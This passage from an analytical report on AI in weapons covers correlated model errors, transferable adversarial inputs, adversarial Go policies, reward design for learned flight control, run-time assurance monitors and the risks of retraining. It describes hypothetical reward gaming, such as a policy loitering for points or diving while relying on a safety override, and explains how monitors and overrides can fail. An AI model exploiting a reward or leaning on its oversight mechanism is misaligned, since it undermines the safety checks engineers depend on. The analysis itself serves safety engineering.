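Rule-based software has shared errors too. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the machine follows the majority of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs without discussing the task with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

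Every program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One California program failed on all 323 inputs that one of the Virginia programs got wrong.

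The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the task required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, not the specification. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The programs in their experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

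*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 were expected. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which the other two programs in a trio could outvote. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, so voting corrected almost none of the mistakes that the programs shared.

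### Errors that different networks share

Developers can train many networks far more cheaply than they can hire many teams, but the networks may not differ much. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks used the same training data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71, even if their designs and starting weights differed. Using separate training data reduced the correlation to 0.58. In a test with handwritten digits, each network was given the digits from a different angle, and the correlation averaged about 0.25.

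The table applies the formula to two recognisers that each miss 1 percent of targets.

| Correlation | Situation | Joint misses per 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1 |
| 0.10 | A tenth of misses share a cause | 11 |
| 0.25 | Different viewing angles | 26 |
| 0.58 | Same images, separate training data | 58 |
| 0.71 | Same images, same training data | 71 |
| 1 | Two copies with the same input | 100 |

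These figures are only illustrative for weapons. The letter recognisers erred about 9 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors might be different at an error rate of 1 percent. Still, their errors overlapped more consistently than those of Knight and Leveson's programs. In 126 of the 162 pairings of a Virginia program with a California one, the two never failed on the same input.

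Bigger differences in design can reduce the errors that models share. The two designs that Gottschalk and colleagues compared differed by only one layer. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared widely used detectors in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector, YOLOv8n, had an error rate of 19 percent. When paired with YOLOv5n, from the same family, the share of errors common to both was 16 percent. With FCOS, which has a different architecture, it was 8 percent.

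Some errors persist across very different model designs. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods, including several kinds of neural network and older statistical methods, on an aerial image of farmland that records about 200 wavelengths at each point. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in each of five training runs. In one run, 83 percent of the wrong labels for the pixels that every method misclassified were the same mistake, labelling one type of land cover as another. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the sensor data did not separate the two types well enough. If a tank and a truck look alike in infrared images, replacing the network may not help distinguish them.

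The largest studies of correlated errors concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

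Voting among such models can be worse than relying on one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote does not identify which model is right. This is only indirect evidence about weapons, because language models share much of their training text. The nearest equivalent in weapons would be several manufacturers adapting the same foundation model or training on the same few collections of radar images.

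### Adversarial inputs that transfer

An adversarial input made for one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer partly to how closely the changes to the input align with the networks' weights. In the earlier example of an image with 10,000 pixels, the changes that raised one network's sum would also raise a second network's sum if most of the second network's weights had the same signs as the first's.

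Attacks do not reliably transfer between models. In one scenario tested in *SwitchPatch* (2025), physical attacks made for one version of the YOLO object detector worked on another version 47 to 50 percent of the time, but on EfficientDet, which has a different design, only 26 to 31 percent of the time. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research that found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular input would fool an unfamiliar network. Using different models together can also help the defender. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that voting among different recognisers made traffic-sign recognition safer, even against adversarial inputs.

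Munitions that share a network are much easier to fool if an opponent recovers one intact and can extract the network, because the opponent can then test camouflage or markings against the exact software that the others carry.

### What diversity costs

Using different types of sensor probably offers the most protection, because snow or camouflage that hides a tank from an infrared camera may not hide it from radar. Gottschalk and colleagues found some support for this. Their networks with different viewing angles were individually right 70 to 82 percent of the time, but five of them together reached 89 percent. When five networks all saw the same images, combining them improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

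More sensors add weight and cost, and *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) points out that parallel systems also need extra computing and synchronisation. Synchronisation can itself create interactions. Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres a second along a row of parked vehicles 10 metres apart, and its radar data arrive 0.2 seconds late. If the software ignores the delay, it places each radar reading 10 metres from the correct position. The infrared recogniser misclassifies a truck as a tank, and the radar correctly detects a real tank beside it. The software matches the two reports and records the truck as a tank identified by both sensors.

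A poor rule for combining results can also waste the benefit. When Nagao and Machida gave one detector five cameras instead of one, the errors common to every view fell from 19 to 10 percent, but under majority voting the overall detection score also fell, from 0.522 to 0.374. They scored every camera against what the central one could see, so objects hidden or displaced in the other views lowered the combined score.

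When military images are scarce, dividing them into separate training sets leaves each network with less to learn from. Developers can instead train networks to avoid one another's mistakes, but too much pressure to do so makes the networks less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues found that mild pressure raised the joint accuracy of two networks by almost 1 percentage point. Strong pressure reduced the correlation below 0.3 but also cut average accuracy from 91 to 72 percent.

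A rule-based cross-check can catch errors that come from training data, for example by rejecting any "tank" longer than 8 metres. It will also reject some real tanks, such as one towing a trailer. The check is not fully independent of the network if it measures the box that the network drew. If the network draws a 7-metre box around part of a coach and labels it a tank, the box will pass the check. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines a similar dependence in self-driving cars, where a verified safety layer takes lane information from the learned software. The safety proof assumes that the function supplying the lane information fails independently of the function that the safety layer checks.

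Designers must also decide what happens when two recognisers disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems with a safe response to disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected, and backup procedures still allowed a safe landing. Swedish railway signals turned red when their programs disagreed. Some weapons, such as the guns that defend a ship against missiles, have no safe response.

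These costs partly support Perrow's warning about redundancy. Knight and Leveson also note that adding components can make a system less reliable. But the added interactions do not always outweigh the benefit, and some forms of diversity add few connections inside any one weapon. An armed force could, for example, divide its hundred munitions evenly among four different networks. An input that fooled one network would affect 25 munitions instead of 100, unless it fooled the others too. If each network has a 1 percent chance of being fooled and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group fails rises from 1 to about 4 percent. Failures would be smaller but more frequent, and crews would have to learn four sets of weaknesses.

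## Learned control of flight and manoeuvre

The recogniser's errors carry over to a learned policy that steers a weapon. The policy also adds a difficulty, because each of its actions partly determines its next input.

### Training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, training starts with a policy whose actions are close to random. At each step of a simulated flight, the simulator gives the policy the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, applies the action the policy returns, and calculates where the aircraft will be a fraction of a second later. It then adds or subtracts points, and the policy's score is called its reward.

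Suppose the policy turns left half the time and right half the time in a certain situation. Over a thousand trials, flights with a left turn average 8 points and those with a right turn average 4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of a left turn slightly, perhaps to 52 percent, and runs more trials, without ever recording why turning left was better.

Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy that flies a small drone to intercept other drones. The network turns filtered camera measurements directly into commands for the throttle and control surfaces, so it replaces both the guidance rule and the autopilot. It beat proportional navigation and another classical rule under most conditions in simulation, and it intercepted manoeuvring targets in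 real flights.

### What a stability margin guarantees

An engineer who designs a controller by hand can often calculate how inaccurate the model of the aircraft can be before the controller fails. Suppose an aircraft is 10 degrees off its heading, and at each step the controller corrects half of the error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the rudder is three times as effective as the engineer assumed, the nose first swings 5 degrees past the correct heading but still settles. At four times, it swings indefinitely between 10 degrees on one side and 10 degrees on the other, and beyond that the swings grow, so this controller has a gain margin of 4.

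Delay reduces the margin for error in the rudder's assumed effectiveness. If each correction responds to the error one step earlier, the swings grow once the rudder is more than twice as effective as assumed. With a delay of three steps, the controller is unstable even if the rudder behaves exactly as expected.

How strongly a policy network corrects an error depends on all its inputs at once, so a measurement at one speed and bank angle may not hold at another. Researchers have proved limits on the outputs of some small networks, such as those for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the complexity of larger networks often rules out rigorous guarantees.

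Hand-designed controllers have weaker guarantees than the heading example suggests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that aerospace engineers typically use highly simplified models, each a good approximation only near certain flight conditions. A margin calculated from such a model may be wrong under other conditions, but the engineer at least knows which conditions the model covers.

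Designers can also limit what the network controls. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated fighter by commanding throttle, roll rate and g-force, and the aircraft's own control system carried out those commands. The interceptor's network moves the control surfaces directly, with no hand-designed layer in between.

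### When the reward omits something

Training raises a policy's score, which may not capture everything the designers wanted. In a 60-second trial, for example, a policy might earn one point for each second it keeps the target in view and 30 points for reaching it. A policy that reaches the target after 10 seconds would get 40 points, while one that circles nearby for the whole minute would get 60. Van Hamersveld and colleagues removed the incentive to loiter by shrinking the interception bonus over time.

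They also capped the reward for closing in quickly so that it would not encourage aggressive dives. They penalised jerky commands, losing sight of the target and flying close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The reward for keeping the target in the middle of the camera image also favoured chasing the target from behind, so the team kept its weight low enough that it would not determine the whole pursuit.

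The reward meant to improve the camera's view also changed the flight path, a side effect that resembles multiple and interacting controls, one of Perrow's indicators. Designers can find such effects by watching simulated flights, but an omission from the reward is harder to notice. If nobody thought to penalise flying low over houses, and the simulator contained no houses, the policy might fly low over them in service whenever that saved a second. The policy would be working as trained, so the danger would arise without any part failing, as in Dulac and colleagues' objection to Perrow.

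### From the simulator to the air

A policy can also exploit features of the simulator that the real aircraft lacks. If simulated measurements arrive instantly, strong corrections may earn the best score. The same corrections could make a real aircraft swing from side to side, as in the heading example, if its camera software takes several steps to report a target.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's conditions from trial to trial. The interceptor's simulator added measurement noise, errors that persisted for a while, periods without detection, and delays.

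Randomisation covers only the differences between simulation and reality that designers think of. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that stalling was one of their main problems, and discouraged it instead of modelling what happens after a stall. If a gust stalled the real drone, the policy would have to control it in conditions absent from its training. Flight tests are the main way to discover such gaps. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls it critical to fly agents after training them in simulation, to check how flight differs from the simulation.

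Small errors can also compound, because the policy acts on the results of its own earlier actions. Suppose a policy that makes 50 decisions a second has drifted 10 centimetres from the right path. If each action reduces the drift by 2 percent, less than a millimetre remains after five seconds, but if each action increases it by 2 percent, the drift reaches 14 metres. A tester who compared single actions with the correct ones might hardly notice the difference between these two policies. Growing drift also takes the aircraft into situations that were rare in training, where the next action is likely to be worse. When the policy reduces drift, feedback is useful because it keeps correcting errors, including many that nobody predicted.

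### Superhuman play and strange losses

The board game Go has exact rules, so a Go program has no gap between simulator and reality. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, still found ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

KataGo trained by playing against itself. One part of its network proposes moves and another estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to search possible continuations. Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, which is designed to exploit one particular opponent, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

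Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching. The team then added a rule to prevent early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The second attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at a search setting that makes KataGo stronger than the best human players. It also won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a move could take over an hour.

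Even amateurs can beat this attacker. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

Later defences worked well only against known attacks. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo searched more deeply. *Beyond the Board* reports that a newer attacker won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network. Much deeper search cut this to 27 percent.

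In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. None withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring trick. Further training raised the old attacker's win rate against the network trained on ring positions from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defence.

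Like adversarial inputs, adversarial policies matter more for deliberate attacks than for accidents. Although people had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. But their experiments also show that a policy with a high average score can still fail badly in some situations, and that its own estimate of success may give almost no warning. Gleave and colleagues had earlier found adversarial policies in simulated robotics, which is closer to flight control than Go is, though the policies they attacked were weaker than people.

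### The X-62A and its successors

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its Air Combat Evolution tests on it with the Air Force's Test Pilot School. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their AI software in early December 2022 and made several flights over several days. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a live aircraft.

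*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes mock dogfights between the AI-controlled X-62A and a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

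The tests showed that a learned policy can fly a fighter in mock close combat, but they provide little evidence of how often one would fail. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, having no interventions would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 13 percent of flights need one. The software kept changing, so the flights did not test one fixed system. The number of changed lines of code does not measure the gap between simulator and aircraft, because engineers change software for many reasons.

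More recent tests have connected AI control to live sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used infrared data to intercept an airborne target. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts in eight flights. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes other tests on the same aircraft.

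In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, one of a group of converted jets called VENOM (DARPA, 2026). The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. By October, the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for further X-62 tests in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

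The official accounts of the 2026 fighter tests do not describe how engineers built the agents, so parts of the agents may be hand-written rules or planning algorithms. The interceptor drone is a clearer case of learned control, and it had no safety pilot aboard.

### How run-time assurance works

An Air Force Research Laboratory official credits the X-62A's safety trip system with letting the team update its AI agents and fly them again within hours. Run-time assurance also separates safety from the learned controller by having a simple, verified monitor override the controller when it nears a safety limit.

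Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with a safety system for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

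Suppose a drone flown by a learned policy is descending at 100 metres a second over flat ground, and its designers want it to stay at least 50 metres up. The backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre. It first takes one second to roll the wings level, during which the drone falls 100 metres. It then reduces the rate of descent by 40 metres a second every second, so the pull-up takes 2.5 seconds and uses another 125 metres. Many times a second, the monitor subtracts the total of 225 metres from the current height to predict how low the drone would go if the backup took over now. The switching condition is met when this prediction falls to 50 metres.

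| Time (seconds) | Height (metres) | Predicted lowest height (metres) | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 775 | Policy |
| 5 | 500 | 275 | Policy |
| 7 | 300 | 75 | Policy |
| 7.25 | 275 | 50 | Backup takes over |
| 8.25 | 175 | 50 | Backup, with wings now level |
| 10.75 | 50 | 50 | Backup, with the descent stopped |

A monitor that checked only the current height would not act until the drone was at 50 metres, far too late to save it. The prediction does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers can verify the monitor and backup without understanding the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat this verification when they change the policy.

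Switching too early also causes trouble because it interrupts the mission. The engineers who developed Auto GCAS asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that a rescue begun with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. One pilot warned that a single false rescue would probably make pilots turn the system off.

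### What the switch adds

The switch can create new interactions. Once the drone in the example has pulled up, the switching condition no longer holds. If the policy regains control immediately and dives again, the backup takes over once more. Hobbs and colleagues call these abrupt changes chatter, and warn that they can wear out actuators and interrupt other components. A latched switch prevents rapid repetition by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is true. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

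Singletary and colleagues tried to avoid abrupt switching by blending the pilot's commands with the backup's. Their system, Guardrails, gives the backup a larger share as the aircraft approaches a limit. For example, if the pilot commands 1 g, the backup commands 3 g and the backup's share is 25 percent, the blended command is 1.5 g. They tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot trying to exceed the limits. The tests therefore show how the override works with a person, but a learned policy's commands might conflict with it in different ways.

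The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but near the altitude limits it bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed one way and the backup pushed the other. Both were doing what the test required, so the bobbing came from their combination rather than a broken part. A stronger backup would have reduced it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The g-force also exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. Guardrails did not control speed, and in some tests the aircraft slowed rapidly.

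A policy trained without an override would first encounter one in flight. When the backup returns control, the aircraft may be climbing steeply at low speed, a state the policy rarely reached in training. The policy's inputs may also not match what the aircraft did. The interceptor's network receives its own previous command as an input, so if an override had replaced that command, the network would be responding to an action the aircraft never took.

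Engineers can include the override in training, where researchers call it a shield, but the policy may then come to depend on it. If the simulated override always pulls up in time and the reward has no penalty for triggering it, the policy could earn the highest score by diving hard and relying on the override to recover.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers a loose comparison from games. Policies trained by self-play did worse when an adversary removed some of their actions, and retraining with those actions missing led to even larger losses. A safety override is not timed to do the most damage, so its effect should be milder. Still, a policy may not adapt to a restriction even after training with it.

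The override also needs rules about when to stay off. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or after a failure in a supporting subsystem. For example, Hobbs and colleagues write that a faulty navigation system must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

An attacking munition is a harder case, because it is supposed to hit something on the ground. Its designers would have to switch off ground-collision protection for the final dive, which makes the engagement decision an input to the safety system. If the recogniser mislabelled a truck as a tank, that error could then disable the protection. If the operator cancelled the attack with the munition at 150 metres, restoring the protection would not help, because the pull-up in the example needs 225 metres. The designers would need another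 backup, such as steering towards empty ground.

Run-time assurance can still remove more interactions than it adds. If its sensors work and its model is accurate enough, it prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground whatever the network outputs, so engineers do not have to trace how the network's weights combine. It only helps with hazards that a monitor can check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing work focuses on local safety, such as avoiding collisions, and proposes checking whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. A munition could avoid every obstacle but use up the battery power it needed to return. A monitor of height, speed and g-force also would not intervene if the policy flew smoothly towards a bus that the recogniser had labelled a tank.

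## Weapons whose models are retrained or adapt in service

A run-time monitor that predicts how low a drone will fly can stay in place when engineers replace the drone's control policy. The thresholds engineers chose, the evidence testers gathered, and what crews learned from experience about when to distrust the model all depend more closely on one particular set of weights.

Armed forces can update a weapon's model in three ways. They can use a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed until developers send out a replacement. They can tune the model between missions by training it a little further on recent images from the area where the weapon will fly. Or they can let the weapon adjust its own weights while it operates, which researchers call online adaptation.

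### Learning before the fight and during it

Contrary to a common belief, not every weapon with a neural network learns as it fights. In November 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) credited machine-learning systems with an "ability to adapt in real time" and warned that they exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. For the warning, the article links to a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players discovered surprising tactics during training, over many millions of games. If the researchers had then frozen the weights, the players would have stopped learning, though they could still have surprised a newcomer.

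The word "adapt" causes some of the confusion, because a weapon can react to what its camera sees even when its network is frozen. A frozen network still gives different outputs for different images. The tracker revises its estimate of the target's position many times a second, and some trackers also refresh a stored picture of the target as the weapon gets closer. These updates change the data stored during one flight, but not how the recogniser distinguishes a tank from a truck.

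The article's main case can also be explained without learning in flight. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three people in Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Flying without a link to its operators, it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's concern about unpredictability still applies, because a frozen network can also behave in ways that nobody foresaw. Investigators who have a copy of a frozen model can at least rerun it, but if the model kept changing, they would need a record of its weights throughout the flight.

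Single-use munitions gain little from online adaptation. Training requires correct labels, and no one supplies them while a drone is flying to its target. Anything the drone learned would be lost on impact unless it first transmitted its updated weights, which jamming often prevents.

### What is known about weapons in service

The public evidence on drones fits frozen models best. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. It adds that Russia has come closest to full autonomy by repeatedly revising its V2U drone, though no country has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. CSIS does not explain how either side updates its models, but developers revising a drone is different from the drone adapting on its own. Project Maven's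 developers also worked with replaceable models.

There is less evidence that models are tuned between missions, although this is feasible wherever a unit collects its own video. The quick updates to the X-62A's agents between flights are weak evidence about weapons in service, because the X-62A is a test aircraft.

Air-defence and electronic warfare crews have long changed settings and libraries of known radars between missions, as Aegis crews do with their packages of parameters. People can read those changes line by line, which they cannot do with new weights. Online adaptation is most likely in electronic warfare, because a jammer is not destroyed by use and can often detect within seconds whether a radar has reacted. In the early 2010s, DARPA began funding research into jammers that would learn to counter unfamiliar radars. Public sources do not establish whether any jammer or air-defence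 system in service retrains a network during combat, and such a capability could easily be kept secret.

Governments are preparing for the possibility that weapons will keep learning in service. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI, mentions online learning as something to manage when a system is deployed.

### How a weapon could teach itself a mistake

The two-weight tank detector from the beginning, s = 0.5 × length + 4 × heat − 6, scores the 12-metre coach at 0.97. Suppose a munition uses this detector and trains on every object that scores above 0.9 as a confirmed tank. It would then train on the coach as if it were a tank. Suppose also that it follows the coach for one minute at thirty frames a second and takes one training step per frame, with the same step size as in the earlier example.

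Each step makes the model slightly more likely to classify long objects as tanks. After 1,800 steps, the weight on length has risen from 0.5 to about 0.85. A 6-metre truck that scored 0.14 before the flight now scores 0.59, although the munition has not encountered a truck.

A weapon that adapts online can change its behaviour without any part breaking and before anyone has had time to examine the new weights. When developers send out a replacement model instead, there are days or weeks for checks. In Perrow's terms, online adaptation removes that slack and so tightens the coupling between an early error and everything the weapon does afterwards.

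Designers can limit the danger by restricting what may change. If the weapon can adjust only its score threshold, and only between 0.85 and 0.95, engineers can test it at both ends of the range. False identifications will be most common at 0.85 and missed targets at 0.95, so the two tests cover the worst setting for each kind of error. Engineers have no equally simple way to test the worst case when thousands of weights can change at once.

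### What an update can break

Tuning a model on new data can destroy skills it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the late 1980s. It happens because training adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and nothing protects the weights that the model relied on to handle earlier ones.

Suppose a unit with the same small detector moves to a cold region, where tanks stand for hours with their engines off. The detector misses them. The unit tunes it on local images, which happen to show only cold tanks and small cars, and the formula becomes s = 1.5 × length + 1 × heat − 8.5.

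| Object | Length (metres) | Heat | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, engine running | 7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Tank, engine cold | 7 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Small car | 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Truck | 6 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The update clearly succeeds on the unit's own images, but the model now confuses trucks with tanks because nothing in those images trained it to keep them apart. A test on local images would not reveal this, so the unit would find out only when a truck drove into view.

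The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Training might then produce s = 4 × length + 1 × heat − 26.5, which gives the cold tank 0.85 and the truck 0.10. But the unit needs access to the old training data, which may be secret or too large to send to the front. Someone also has to decide which old skills still matter.

Even if an update preserves everything the model could already do, it can change the model's scores so that the old thresholds no longer suit them, just as a new detector can make a tracker's thresholds unsuitable. An update can also make what operators have learned about the model's errors out of date. For example, a crew's recogniser might make 10 errors in every 100 labels, nearly all of them on tractors. The crew knows this, checks every "tank" label near a farm and catches nine of the ten errors. A new version makes only 5 errors per 100 labels, but they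 are scattered among buses, sheds and snow-covered cars. The crew still checks near farms and catches only one of the five. Four errors now get past the crew instead of one, even though the recogniser makes half as many.

This loss should shrink as the crew learns the new version, unless the next update arrives first. Developers could help by listing the kinds of object that the old and new versions classify differently and letting crews practise on those before the update goes into service.

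Updates also rarely reach a whole force at once. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands a month, so some drones will be in storage or out of contact when a new version appears. If a drone's detector, tracker and radar library each exist in three versions, there are 27 possible combinations, and developers may have tested only a few.

Different versions of a model can use different lists of labels. An old version might label every lorry a "truck", while a new one separates "truck" from "fuel tanker". When a new drone passes a track labelled "fuel tanker" to an older munition, the munition's written rules have no entry for that label. The munition will not attack the tanker if its rules list what it may attack, but if they list what it must not attack, and the list contains "truck", the tanker is no longer protected. Both programs are working as written,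 and the danger exists only while the two versions are in service together.

Mixing versions does have one advantage, since different versions may not share the tendency of identical copies to err together. A force that wants this benefit would do better to plan for it by fielding versions it has tested together.

### How many trials a new version needs

Testing can catch many of these problems, but strong evidence of a low failure rate requires many trials. If a weapon fails in a share p of encounters, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent and 3,000 trials, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. In general, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about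 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

The rule applies only when no trial fails. With one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to establish the same bound, and with two, about 6,300.

The trials must also be independent and representative. Three thousand consecutive frames of one parked truck are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. If only 150 of the trials, or 5 percent, took place in snow and none of those failed, the bound for snow is 3/150, or 2 percent, which is twenty times the overall bound.

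At one an hour for eight hours a day, 3,000 live trials take 375 days. A force that replaced its model every month would need 36,000 trials a year to establish the same bound for each version from scratch. Testing a recogniser is much faster if suitable recordings exist, because it can process thousands of recorded images in minutes. Recordings are less useful for testing a policy that steers, or a detector that aims its own camera, because the recorded scene does not respond to what the software does.

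Frequent retraining also increases the chance that an unreliable version will pass testing by luck. A version that fails in 0.1 percent of encounters has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers produce twenty versions with this failure rate and give each a fresh set of trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Evaluators can interpret a pass correctly only if the developers also report the versions that failed.

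Trial results for an old version do not automatically apply to a new one, because the two have different weights. Engineers can reuse part of the old evidence by running both versions on the same images and counting how often their outputs differ. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its failure rate is at most the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement.

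For example, suppose testers have shown that the old version's failure rate is below 0.1 percent, and both versions give the same output on 30,000 independent images. By the 3/n rule, the disagreement rate is below 0.01 percent, so the new version's failure rate is below 0.11 percent. The confidence in this result is at least 90 percent instead of 95, because either bound could be wrong. This check takes much less work than repeating the original test because nobody has to label the 30,000 images.

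An update meant to correct errors will produce disagreements between the old and new versions. If they differ on 300 of the 30,000 images, people can label those 300 and see which version was right. The comparison is most persuasive for small corrections. It helps little when the update is for a new battlefield, because the old evidence did not cover it.

Online adaptation defeats this approach altogether unless designers restrict it, since the weights that testers examined are out of date soon after take-off.

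### When strikes supply the training data

The combat data that developers want to use to retrain a weapon are a biased sample, because the weapon's own decisions helped to select them.

Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. It labels 80 vehicles as tanks, of which 60 are tanks and 20 are trucks, and munitions attack all 80. Analysts then study video of the 80 wrecks, but nobody checks the other 920 vehicles, which include 40 tanks. The collected data contain no examples of the tanks the recogniser missed, so retraining on these data cannot directly correct those misses.

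The strike assessments may also be wrong. A burnt-out truck is hard to identify from the air, and an analyst who knows that the software labelled it a tank may accept the label. If analysts record 10 of the 20 trucks as tanks, the weapon appears to have been right 70 times out of 80, or 88 percent, when the true figure is 75 percent. One in seven of the "tanks" in the next training set is then a truck. The next version is trained on these errors as if they were correct, and will probably be more confident about them.

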